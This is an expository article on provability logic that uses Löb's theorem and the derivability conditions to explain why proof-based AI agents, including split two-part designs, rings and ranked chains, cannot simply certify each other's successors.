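# Bicameral and split-agent designs: why two formal reasoners cannot simply certify each other

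## Certifying another reasoner: the logic needed

A bicameral, or split-agent, design divides an artificial agent into two reasoners, each of which approves the other's successors. The motive comes from mathematical logic. An agent that acts only on formal proofs cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable, so it has no grounds for building a new agent that reasons the same way. Splitting the agent seems to avoid this problem because neither half has to prove its own reasoning reliable.

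The agent has a goal and a fixed list of axioms. Before acting, it searches for a proof from those axioms that the action is safe, meaning that the action either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters. It may act if it finds a proof, and otherwise does nothing. This standard is strict but clear for an action such as opening a valve. Building another agent is harder to judge, because the new agent will later act on its own proofs in situations its builder never considered. The builder has to show that whatever the new agent proves safe really is safe.

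An agent cannot certify a new agent by working out in advance what the new agent will do. Much of the research on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory behind safe AI. In the paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it must reason about the successor in general terms. They admit that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend the proof-based model as the best formal picture of abstract reasoning then available.

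### Theories and coded proofs

A theory is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with the ordinary rules of logic. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check it. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* entry presents PA as seven basic axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, it holds of every number. The seven axioms without induction form a weak theory called Q. Every theory from here on contains PA. Agent A reasons in a theory S, and agent B in a theory T.

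The axioms of PA are about numbers, not proofs. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to express statements about proofs in arithmetic by assigning a code number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer stores a text file as one long binary number. Checking whether the number x codes a T-proof of the formula with code y is then a calculation that arithmetic can express. So "some number codes a T-proof of P" is a sentence of arithmetic, abbreviated □_T P, or □P when only one theory is under discussion. This sentence contains the code number of P rather than P itself, so its truth does not by itself guarantee that P is true. For example, if P is a false axiom of T, then □_T P is true even though P is false.

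Let ⊥ stand for a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, is ¬□_T ⊥, which means that no number codes a T-proof of ⊥.

### What a theory can prove about proofs

The argument relies mainly on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) credits the first two to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and the last to Martin Löb.

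- D1: if T proves P, then T proves □P. Suppose T proves 2 + 2 = 4. That proof has some code number n. Confirming that n codes a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation, so T proves that such a number exists.
- D2: T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Take a proof of "if 77 divides 1,001, then 7 divides 1,001" and a proof of "77 divides 1,001". Put one after the other, add "7 divides 1,001" as a last line, and the result is a proof of that line. The recipe is the same for every P and Q, and T can prove that it always works.
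- D3: T proves □P → □□P. Nobody has found a PA-proof of Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA nevertheless proves that if there is such a proof, there is also a proof that there is one.

D3 amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, with no actual proof to inspect, only the supposition that one exists. That is laborious. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, puts it at about a dozen pages of tedious work. (Some authors, including those of the encyclopedia entry on Gödel, number D2 and D3 the other way round.)

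D3 is one case of a more general fact, provable Σ1-completeness. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a mechanical test or, equivalently, that some search halts. "There is an odd perfect number" is a Σ1 sentence because a program can try 1, 3, 5 and so on, and halt when it finds an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. If the search halts, the finite record of the run gives a proof of the sentence in T. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves P → □_T P for every Σ1 sentence P. Mathematicians do not know whether an odd perfect number exists, but PA proves that if one does, PA can prove that one exists.

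A search that runs forever leaves no finite record, and a true statement that some search never halts may have no proof. Con(T) is a statement of this kind, since it means that a search through T's proofs will never find a proof of ⊥.

A theory can verify the same thing about other theories, even ones with which it has little in common. Kurahashi notes that Solomon Feferman proved the result for Q, and from there the general case takes two steps:

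1. For every Σ1 sentence P, S proves P → □_Q P.
2. Q has only seven axioms. T proves each of them, and S can confirm this by checking seven proofs. So S proves □_Q P → □_T P, and therefore P → □_T P.

S need not assume that the rest of T's axioms are true. The statement that S proves R, written □_S R, is itself a Σ1 sentence, because it says that a search for a proof succeeds. Substituting it for P shows that S proves □_S R → □_T □_S R. In other words, agent A can prove that whenever its own theory proves a statement, agent B's theory proves that A's theory proves it. Mutual certification fails because of this fact.

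### Löb's theorem

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability: is it provable or not? Löb answered three years later that it is, and his argument showed a good deal more. In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry gives it, the theorem runs:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

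PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it already proves P. This is surprising, because someone who believes that PA proves only truths would expect it to prove the statement for every P, including sentences that nobody has settled.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. Applied to the property "if the formula with this code is provable, then P", the lemma gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. The lemma does not guarantee that the two have the same meaning, so "if I am provable, then P" is only an informal reading of L. If T proves □P → P, then each of the following lines is a theorem of T.

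1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → P), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □P → P, the assumption.
9. □L → P, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. P, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any P. The assumption enters only at line 8, and P then follows in four steps. *The Unprovability of Consistency* compares the argument to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces truth with provability, and the result is a theorem instead of a paradox because T usually does not prove line 8. A theory that proved line 8 for every P would also prove every P.

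Löb also showed that PA can prove a version of the theorem about itself: □(□P → P) → □P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), Löb's theorem gives a T-proof of ⊥, and T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove its own consistency. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) derives the second theorem this way. Gödel only sketched a proof, and Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed one in 1939.

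A designer could define "provable" differently so that T can prove a version of its own consistency, but the derivability conditions may then no longer all hold. Under a definition J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936, P is provable if some number codes a proof of P and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬P. For a consistent theory, this picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary definition, and T can prove that T is "consistent" in Rosser's sense. However, the derivability conditions do not all hold for this definition, and an exercise in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* suggests that D3 (numbered D2 in the book) is the one likely to fail. If P is provable in Rosser's sense, a finite check confirms this, so there is an ordinary proof of the statement "P is provable in Rosser's sense". D3 also requires that no proof of that statement's negation have a smaller code number,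 and T cannot rule out such a proof without assuming its own consistency. Rosser's definition therefore seems a poor basis for trusting a successor, because an agent using it could no longer infer, from the supposition that the successor had proved something, that the successor could also prove that it had.

### What A might accept about B

Suppose agent B wants to act on a proof of P. How much must agent A believe about B's theory before A can rely on P?

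In the least demanding case, B gives A the finished proof. A checks it and can then prove □_T P. If S contains the axioms that the proof uses, A can repeat the argument line by line and conclude P. Löb's theorem does not interfere, even when S and T are the same theory. But A needs the actual proof. An agent that required one for each of its successor's actions would have to supervise forever and keep up with a successor that may think much faster than it does.

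A might instead prove Con(T), which covers all of B's future proofs at once, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, T could be PA plus the axiom □_PA ⊥, "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but T is still consistent, because a contradiction from the axiom would amount to a PA-proof of Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem excludes. If B reasons in T and considers starting a pump that switches off only when a program searching through all PA-proofs finds a contradiction, B can prove that the pump will switch off, even though it never will.

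If A can prove Con(T), it can rely on B for every claim that some search never halts. Suppose, for example, that a program can simulate the environment and B proves that a certain valve never opens. If the valve did open, a finite run of the simulation would show it, and by Σ1-completeness T would also prove that the valve opens. T would then be inconsistent. A still cannot rely on B for claims that something will eventually happen, such as the one about the pump.

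To rely on everything B proves, A needs the soundness schema for T, which consists of the sentence □_T P → P for each sentence P. Con(T) is the instance where P is ⊥. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines truth, so "everything T proves is true" cannot be written as a single sentence, and the schema has to be a collection. A certifies B when S proves this schema, either in full or for a stated class of sentences. Löb's theorem shows that if S and T are the same theory, T proves □_T P → P only if it already proves P.

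### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which MIRI released. According to the announcement post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors built like itself, which in turn approve successors like themselves, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

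Their set-up has a parent that reasons in S and a possible successor that reasons in T. Write Safe(a) for the statement that if the successor takes action a, then either the goal is achieved or nothing important happens. By reading the successor's design, the parent can prove that its motors move only after it has found a proof:

(1) For every action a, if the successor takes a, then □_T Safe(a).

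The parent also has to check that no harm follows if the successor does nothing at all, which is usually easy. What it needs in order to approve the successor is this:

(2) For every action a, if the successor takes a, then Safe(a).

The step from (1) to (2) is □_T Safe(a) → Safe(a), an instance of the soundness schema for T. The parent needs such an instance for every action available to the successor, since it does not know which ones the successor will choose. The parent could in principle prove (2) another way, for example by showing that every available action is harmless. But then it would not be relying on the successor's reasoning, and could approve any agent with the same available actions.

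Suppose the successor uses the parent's own theory, so that T is S, and let h be a harmful action available to it. The parent needs S to prove □_S Safe(h) → Safe(h), which says only that h is safe if S proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, S then proves Safe(h). A parent able to certify an exact copy of itself could therefore also prove that harmful actions are safe, so its proofs would be worthless. Restricting the schema to statements about safety does not help, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence individually.

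A stronger successor fares no better. Suppose T contains all of S's axioms and S can verify this.

1. S proves □_S P → □_T P, since every S-proof is also a T-proof.
2. If S certifies T, S proves □_T P → P.
3. Together these give □_S P → P, and Löb's theorem gives P.

So S would again prove every sentence in the certified class. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent acting only on proofs can certify only successors whose theories are weaker than its own. The successor may run on faster hardware and search for proofs more cleverly, but it cannot prove everything its parent could.

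Standard set theory, ZFC, proves every instance of PA's soundness schema, so a parent that reasons in ZFC can certify a successor that reasons in PA. ZFC also proves that the player always wins the hydra game, in which a many-headed monster grows new heads each time the player cuts one off. PA proves this for hydras of any one given height, but not for all heights together, so the successor loses that theorem and any plan that depends on it. When the successor builds its own agent, it must choose a theory weaker than PA, and each later generation must choose a weaker one still. Starting from a much stronger theory only postpones the problem.

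The parent can adopt the soundness of its own theory, S, as a new axiom, and if S was sound, the enlarged theory is sound too. But the enlarged theory proves the soundness of S, not of itself, so the parent can now certify a successor that uses S but still cannot certify one that uses the enlarged theory. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows the same process with consistency statements added to ZFC, through infinitely many stages, and the second incompleteness theorem applies again at each stage.

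Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but acknowledged in their abstract that these only partially addressed "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

### From one agent to two

Löb's theorem applies only when the theory that proves □_T P → P is T itself. The argument about stronger successors could apply the theorem to S only because T contained S. If neither theory contains the other, that argument does not apply. Gödel's second theorem has the same limit. It rules out a theory proving its own consistency, but many theories prove the consistency of others.

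This suggests giving the agent two halves, A with the theory S and B with the theory T, and choosing the theories so that each proves the soundness schema of the other. When A wants to build a successor that reasons in S, it submits the design to B. B's theory proves that whatever S proves is true, so B can approve. When B wants a successor that reasons in T, A does the same for B. Neither half asserts its own soundness, and no successor has to be weaker than the agent it replaces. The weakness is that each half can also work out within its own theory what the other half proves about it.

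## The two-part agent and the step that breaks it

Suppose a two-part agent runs a reservoir. Half A reasons in the formal system S, half B reasons in the formal system T, and each can approve only the other's successors. Companies use a similar rule when two managers approve each other's expenses. No published paper seems to propose exactly this design. The proof that it fails uses only textbook facts about provability.

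### One round of upgrades

A wants to replace itself with A′, which reasons in a stronger theory S′. This theory has all the axioms of S and some new ones, so A′ can find safety proofs that A cannot. A sends B the source code of A′, from which B can prove that A′ opens a sluice gate only after finding an S′-proof that opening it is safe. As with a single agent and its successor, B can rely on those proofs only if T certifies S′.

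B proposes its own replacement, B′. B′ reasons in T′, which adds axioms to T, so A can approve B′ only if S certifies T′.

Each certificate also covers the half that is about to retire. For every sentence P:

1. T proves □_S P → □_S′ P, since every S-proof is also an S′-proof.
2. T proves □_S′ P → P, since T certifies S′.
3. So T proves □_S P → P.

B therefore cannot approve A's stronger successor without also certifying A. By the same argument, A cannot approve B′ unless S certifies T. Upgrading A and B one at a time does not help. If A′ takes over first and then judges B′, S′ must certify T′ and therefore T, but T has already certified S′. S′ and T then certify each other, instead of S and T.

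### The collapse

Consistent theories cannot certify each other in this way, because Löb's theorem has a version for two theories:

If S proves □_T P → P and T proves □_S P → P, then S and T both prove P.

The proof starts from B's certificate for A and works out what A can do with it.

1. T proves □_S P → P. This is B's certificate for A.
2. S proves □_T(□_S P → P), because S can check T's proof of line 1.
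3. S proves □_T □_S P → □_T P, from line 2 by D2. (The recipe for joining two proofs works in any theory, and S can prove that it works in T.)
4. S proves □_S P → □_T □_S P, by Σ1-completeness.
5. S proves □_S P → □_T P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. S proves □_T P → P. This is A's certificate for B.
7. S proves □_S P → P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. S proves P, by Löb's theorem.

Exchanging S and T throughout gives a T-proof of P.

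The design breaks at line 3. B's trust in A is a theorem of T, and A relies on T's theorems, so A's trust in B includes B's trust in A. A can reason that if its own theory proved that opening the gate is safe, B could confirm that the proof exists. B relies on A's proofs, so B would also conclude that opening the gate is safe. A relies on B's proofs, so opening the gate would then be safe. Without learning anything about the gate, A has shown that if it can prove the gate safe to open, then the gate is safe to open. The split was supposed to spare A from having to prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, A can therefore prove that opening the gate is safe.

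If the halves certify each other on every sentence, P can be any sentence, including ⊥, so both theories prove a contradiction. The agent can then prove every action safe, including those that would flood the valley.

The theorem also applies to each sentence separately. If A and B trust each other only about whether opening this one gate is safe, both will prove that opening it is safe, whether or not it is.

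In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use a similar loop, which they call a "Löbian circle", to let two programs prove that they will cooperate.

### Certifying less

Both theories are still inconsistent if each half proves only the other's consistency, rather than its soundness. Con(T) is the sentence □_T ⊥ → ⊥, so if S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(S), the inconsistency follows from the two-theory theorem with ⊥ in place of P.

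Suppose S were inconsistent. Some S-proof would then end in a contradiction, and T could confirm this by checking the proof. T also proves that S is consistent, so T would be inconsistent too. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so S proves "if T is consistent, then S is consistent". If S also proves that T is consistent, it proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent theory.

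So at most one half of a consistent pair can prove the other consistent.

Another way to ask for less is to limit the kind of claim. The operators of a reservoir may care mostly that certain things never happen, such as the water topping the dam or all the gates opening at once. Claims of this kind have the form "this search never halts." Logicians call them Π1 sentences, the negations of Σ1 sentences.

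Suppose each half certifies the other only for Π1 sentences, a weaker condition than full soundness. Con(T) is enough for A to rely on B for every such sentence, but this reliance also gives S a proof of Con(T). To see why, consider a program whose only instruction is to halt. The claim that this program never halts is a Π1 sentence, and S can disprove it. If A's certificate covers this claim, S proves that T does not prove it. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so S also proves that T is consistent. Two halves that trust each other for Π1 sentences therefore prove each other consistent, which makes both inconsistent.

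The same reasoning defeats an attempt to divide the work by subject. Suppose A relies on B only about the capacity of tanks, and B relies on A only about the weather. A can prove that a particular tank holds 300 litres, so it can disprove the claim that the tank holds 500. Its certificate covers that false claim too:

1. S proves "if T proves that the tank holds 500 litres, then it does".
2. S proves that the tank does not hold 500 litres.
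3. So S proves that T does not prove that the tank holds 500 litres.
4. So S proves Con(T).

If B can disprove even one claim about the weather that its own certificate covers, T proves Con(S) in the same way and the pair fails, even if the subjects do not overlap.

To avoid this, at least one half's certificate must leave out every claim that this half can disprove. This is a serious restriction, because if the half is A, then S does not prove Con(T), and so S cannot prove that any given sentence is unprovable in T. A may know that the tank holds 300 litres and still be unable to rule out that B will prove it holds 500 and fill it accordingly.

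### Different theories for the two halves

Using two different theories does not provide the hoped-for escape from Löb's theorem. The proof works even if one half uses set theory and the other a quite different kind of theory, as long as a program can list the axioms of each and both contain PA. S proves □_S P → □_T P at line 5 of the collapse even if T does not contain S, because there the implication follows from B's certificate for A.

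Full certification also removes the difference the designer was relying on. Suppose S proves some arithmetical sentence P. T can check the proof, so T proves □_S P, and if T certifies S, T also proves P. T therefore proves every arithmetical theorem of S. If S and T certified each other on every arithmetical sentence, they would have the same arithmetical theorems, even if their axioms looked very different.

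A consistency proof in one direction needs far less agreement between the two halves. Let S be PA plus the axiom Con(PA), and let T be PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". S and T contradict each other, yet S proves Con(T), since S can repeat the argument from the pump example that T is consistent if PA is. T, however, proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that S, which contains PA, is inconsistent too. As an exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, T also proves its own inconsistency.

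Mathematicians have proved that ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent if and only if ZFC is. This result is conditional, so it doesn't certify either theory, and neither theory can prove that the other is consistent.

### Writing the trust in as axioms

A designer could have each half assume that the other is consistent instead of proving it. Let S be PA plus the axiom Con(T), and let T be PA plus the axiom Con(S).

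This looks impossible to write down, since the axioms of S mention T and the axioms of T mention S. The diagonal lemma solves the problem. It supplies a sentence σ for which PA proves

σ ↔ Con(PA + Con(PA + σ)).

Let S be PA + σ, and let T be PA + Con(S). T proves Con(S) because Con(S) is an axiom of T. S proves Con(T) because σ is an axiom of S and Con(T) is the right-hand side of the equivalence. Each theory is PA with one extra axiom, so a program can list the axioms of both.

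S and T are both inconsistent, because the two-theory theorem applies whether a half derived its certificate or its designer wrote it in. PA alone can therefore refute both Con(S) and Con(T).

PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe, and Con(PA) is true, so adding Con(PA) to PA keeps the theory sound. The problem arises because each new axiom refers to a theory that already includes the other new axiom. A designer could avoid this by adding the axioms in stages, with both halves adopting first Con(PA), then Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on. But the two halves then face the same limit as a single agent that keeps adopting the soundness of its own theory. Each half can prove the consistency of the theory its partner used at the previous stage, but not of the theory its partner uses now.

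Some very weak theories are exceptions to Gödel's second theorem. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes arithmetical theories, constructed by Dan Willard, that can prove their own consistency because they cannot prove that every number has a next number. The survey describes them as not completely natural, since Willard used diagonalisation to build some of their axioms. They show that the collapse depends on how much arithmetic each half has, but they are not much help to the designer of a two-part agent. An agent that cannot prove that every number has a next number would struggle to plan very far, and if its theory can prove its own consistency, it does not need a second half to do so.

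### Trusting a partner without knowing its program

Line 2 of the collapse uses S's ability to check T's proofs, so A's theory has to identify T's axioms. One might therefore try to keep each half ignorant of the other's program, or of its own.

Keeping A unaware that S is the theory it reasons in does not help. Löb's theorem depends only on which formulas S proves. If S proves □_S P → P, it also proves P.

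Real ignorance of the program makes more difference. Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) considers an idealised machine that knows basic logic, arithmetic and some axioms about knowledge, and knows nothing false. Alexander proves that such a machine can know either its own code number or that everything it knows is true, but not both. Timothy Carlson had already shown that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code number, as long as it does not know which one.

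These machines express trust using a special symbol for "the machine knows", whereas A and B use an arithmetical formula built from a particular list of axioms. A machine can therefore assert that whatever it knows is true without saying which program generates its knowledge. Adding the program's code number turns this into a claim about one particular program, which brings back the self-reference.

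*Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) extends this work to families of theories that refer to one another. One of its theorems seems to be the nearest published result to the collapse of the two-part agent. The theorem uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity, and a system that assigns code numbers to many of them. Each theory in the family contains PA and some simple axioms about these codes. Alexander measures a theory by the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose code the theory can prove to be genuine.

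Suppose S correctly identifies T's program and asserts that T is right whenever it proves a code genuine. S can then reason as follows:

1. A known program lists all the codes that T proves genuine.
2. All of them are genuine, because T is right about such matters.
3. So there is a genuine code for an ordinal at least as large as all the ordinals on the list.

The ordinal at line 3 is T's own measure, so S's measure must be larger than T's. If T also identifies S's program and asserts that S is right, T's measure must be larger than S's. These two requirements contradict each other, so S and T cannot both be true.

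This theorem has a weaker conclusion than the collapse, since it shows that at least one of the theories is false but not that either is inconsistent. It also needs the extra axioms about ordinals. Its advantage is that S needs to trust T only about which codes are genuine.

Keeping B ignorant of A′'s theory is an awkward remedy for a two-part agent. B approves A′ by reading its source code and proving that it acts only on S′-proofs. If B does not know which theory A′ uses, it cannot tell a sound successor from one whose axioms include a false claim about the dam. It would have to rely on a general assurance that A′ is truthful, and the design does not specify where that assurance would come from.

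### Accepting only finished proofs

The last option is to give up certificates and let each half adopt whatever the other has proved. When B shows A a T-proof of P, A adds P to its own axioms, even if S cannot prove P. B does the same with A's proofs.

This rule avoids the collapse because it applies only when A receives an actual proof. Line 6 of the collapse requires the implication □_T P → P, which A must be able to apply to a proof it merely supposes to exist. *The Unprovability of Consistency* makes a similar distinction for a single theory. If a sound theory proves □P, it also proves P, because □P is then true and so a proof of P exists. But it proves the implication □P → P only when it already proves P.

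If S and T are both sound, A and B can safely adopt each other's theorems, since they only add true sentences to true sentences. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent theory can have false theorems. A blog post on Gödel's theorem (Oxford University Press, 2016) gives a general recipe for such theories: take any consistent and sufficiently strong theory and add the claim that it is inconsistent. Applied to PA, this recipe gives B's theory from the earlier example, where A reasoned in PA plus Con(PA) and B in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". Both theories are consistent, and A can even prove that B's is. Yet if A adopts B's theorem that PA is inconsistent, A's own theory becomes inconsistent. Someone outside the agent has to judge that both theories are true before letting A and B adopt each other's theorems.

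The rule cannot give assurance in advance. If B′ is due to run the reservoir for thirty years, none of its proofs will exist when A has to decide whether to approve it. A would have to either approve B′ without a proof, which the design forbids, or stay on for thirty years to read every proof.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes something similar but more ambitious. Its agent reasons in a logic L and also believes, outside L, that L's conclusions will turn out true in the agent's environment. The agent therefore accepts a proof in L from any source, and it can delegate proving to subordinates with more computing power. A reply to the post objects that L together with this belief is just a new system, L′. The agent can trust others that use L, but it reasons in L′, which does not establish its own soundness.

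The objection also applies to the two-part agent. Once both halves follow the rule, each reasons in effect from the axioms of S and T combined, and a successor that follows the same rule will too. To approve the successor in advance, either half would have to certify the combined theory, which it now uses itself.

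## Longer chains, ranked partners and a shared referee

In the two-part agent, A's trust in B leads back to A. A designer might hope that a longer chain would prevent this. Suppose three reasoners run the reservoir. A (with theory S) certifies B, B (with T) certifies C, and C (with V) certifies A.

### Rings and committees

Even if each reasoner proves only that the next one's theory is consistent, the ring fails, because these proofs can be chained together. If S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(V), then S proves Con(V):

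1. S proves □_V ⊥ → □_T □_V ⊥, by Σ1-completeness.
2. S proves □_T Con(V), because S can check T's proof.
3. S proves □_V ⊥ → □_T ⊥, since by lines 1 and 2 T would prove both that V is inconsistent and that it is not.
4. S proves Con(T), so it proves that V is consistent.

If V also proves Con(S), the same argument shows that S proves Con(S), so S is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that this rules out rings of any length. "S proves Con(T)" is therefore a strict ordering of the consistent theories, like "is taller than" among people.

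Certificates of soundness also chain together. If each member of a ring trusts the next about a single sentence P, then each also trusts itself about P, so by Löb's theorem they all prove P.

The ordering also limits committees with more complicated patterns of certificates. Suppose every member of a finite committee has a certifier on the committee. A chain that runs from any member to its certifier, then to that member's certifier, and so on, must eventually return to an earlier member, which creates a ring. The ordering rules out rings of consistent reasoners, so a finite committee of consistent reasoners must have at least one member whom no other member certifies.

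Requiring agreement does not help either. Suppose A relies on a claim only when B and C have both proved it, and B and C follow the same rule. S then proves "if T and V both prove P, then P", and therefore the weaker statement "if S, T and V all prove P, then P". T and V also prove this weaker statement. The sentences that S, T and V all prove form a theory that contains PA, and a program can list its theorems. This theory proves "if this theory proves P, then P", so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and so do all three reasoners.

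### Ranked partners

Since a reasoner can only certify reasoners that use weaker theories, a designer could rank the theories by strength. Let T0 be PA, and let each T(k+1) be T(k) plus the soundness schema for T(k). If PA is sound, every level is sound. A reasoner at level 5 can certify levels 0 to 4, but not level 5 or above.

Put A at level 5 and B at level 4. If A has to be replaced, only B is left to approve the new A, and B can certify nothing above level 3. From then on the halves take turns:

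1. B, at level 4, approves A′ at level 3.
2. A′ approves B′ at level 2.
3. B′ approves A″ at level 1.
4. A″ approves B″ at level 0.

B″ reasons in PA, which certifies no level, so the replacements stop. A single agent that starts at level 5 can have five successors, at levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The two-part agent goes through the same levels but gets only two successors for each half.

Starting at a higher level only delays the end. Suppose A's theory contains the axioms of every numbered level. A can then certify any of those levels, but it has to pick one, such as level 1,000,000, and the countdown starts from there.

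The designer can avoid the descent by never replacing A. At level 5, A can certify level 4, so it can approve one new B after another at level 4 for as long as the reservoir stands. But this makes A a permanent part of the system. If its hardware wears out, B cannot approve a replacement above level 3, and A cannot certify a copy of itself. No new B outranks A, so the system's strongest theory is the one it started with. B's certificates are also unnecessary, because a single agent at level 5 that stayed in charge and kept rebuilding an assistant at level 4 would do as well.

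### Chains that never reach the bottom

The ladder ends because its levels have whole numbers and there is no level below 0. The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could generate an endless sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay answered him independently. In the version that Łełyk and Walsh give, the answer has two parts:

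- There is a computable sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each theory proves the next consistent.
- No computable sequence of consistent theories containing PA does this if PA proves the general statement "every theory in the sequence proves the next consistent".

So the theorem does not exclude all computable chains, only those whose descent PA can prove. Löb's theorem shows why. Suppose PA proved that every theory in some chain contains PA and proves the next consistent. PA could then reason as follows:

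1. Suppose PA proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent.
2. Each theory contains PA, so each proves that the next is inconsistent.
3. Each also proves that the next is consistent, so every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

So PA would prove "if PA proves that they are all inconsistent, then they are all inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA would prove that they are all inconsistent. The first theory would then prove the second both consistent and inconsistent, so the first theory would be inconsistent.

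Fallenstein wrote up a simple example of a permitted chain, found with Christiano, after a MIRI workshop (*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, 2013). Call its theories F0, F1, F2 and so on. F(n) is PA plus one axiom:

If n does not code a ZFC-proof of ⊥, then F(n+1) is consistent.

Suppose ZFC is consistent. For any particular number, PA can prove that the number does not code a ZFC-proof of ⊥, so F(n) proves Con(F(n+1)). But PA cannot prove this for all n at once, since it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

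To see why the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC were inconsistent and that the smallest code of a contradiction were 3. The axiom of F3 would then add nothing to PA, so F3 would be equivalent to PA, F2 to PA plus Con(PA), and so on up to F0. ZFC proves that every finite chain of this kind is consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, F0 is consistent", or equivalently "if F0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". Now suppose F0 were inconsistent. ZFC could prove this by checking the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem would make it inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, F0 is too. F0 proves that F1 is consistent, and any consistency claim proved by a consistent theory of this kind is true, so F1 is consistent. The same step works for every later theory in the chain. Each new axiom is therefore true, and the theories are sound.

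On this chain the two-part agent never runs out of successors. A starts with F0 and B with F1. B approves A′ with F2, A′ approves B′ with F3, and so on. The approvals cover only claims that something never happens, because a consistency proof supports only those claims. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded computation can determine whether the world has survived up to any given time.

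Each generation is still weaker than the last, because F(n) proves everything that F(n+1) proves and also proves F(n+1) consistent, which F(n+1) cannot do. But the decline eventually stops if strength is measured by proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard way to compare theories. The ordinals cannot rise along the chain, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured, without having checked, that they all have the same ordinal as PA.

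The first theory can even prove that the whole chain descends. If we add Con(ZFC) to F0 as an axiom, the enlarged theory proves that no number codes a ZFC-proof of ⊥, and therefore that every theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. This does not contradict the theorem, which restricts only what PA proves.

A single agent can use Fallenstein's chain just as well, with F0 approving F1, F1 approving F2 and so on, so the chain does not need a second half to keep going.

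### Endless chains with stronger certificates

An agent needs a stronger certificate to trust its successor on more than claims that something never happens. In their 2013 paper on tiling, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a "waterfall" of theories, in which each theory is PA plus the soundness schema for the next. Because the designer writes every certificate in as an axiom, PA can prove that the chain descends, and the Löb argument above then shows that every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

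Stiennon (2013), in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a different proof, due mainly to Will Sawin. The waterfall's definition is circular, since each theory refers to the next, so one can treat it as an equation to solve. One solution makes every theory inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory that trusts it must accept every sentence and is inconsistent too. Sawin used Löb's theorem to show that corresponding theories in any two solutions prove the same sentences, so the theories are inconsistent in every solution.

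Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described a waterfall that is consistent if ZFC is, but Fallenstein notes that its theories are unsound. Albert Visser had built a similar chain in 1988. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, each theory includes the soundness schema for the next unless a contradiction in ZF has turned up among the codes checked so far. Visser's theories are consistent, but they prove false claims that some search halts, like the earlier claim about the pump.

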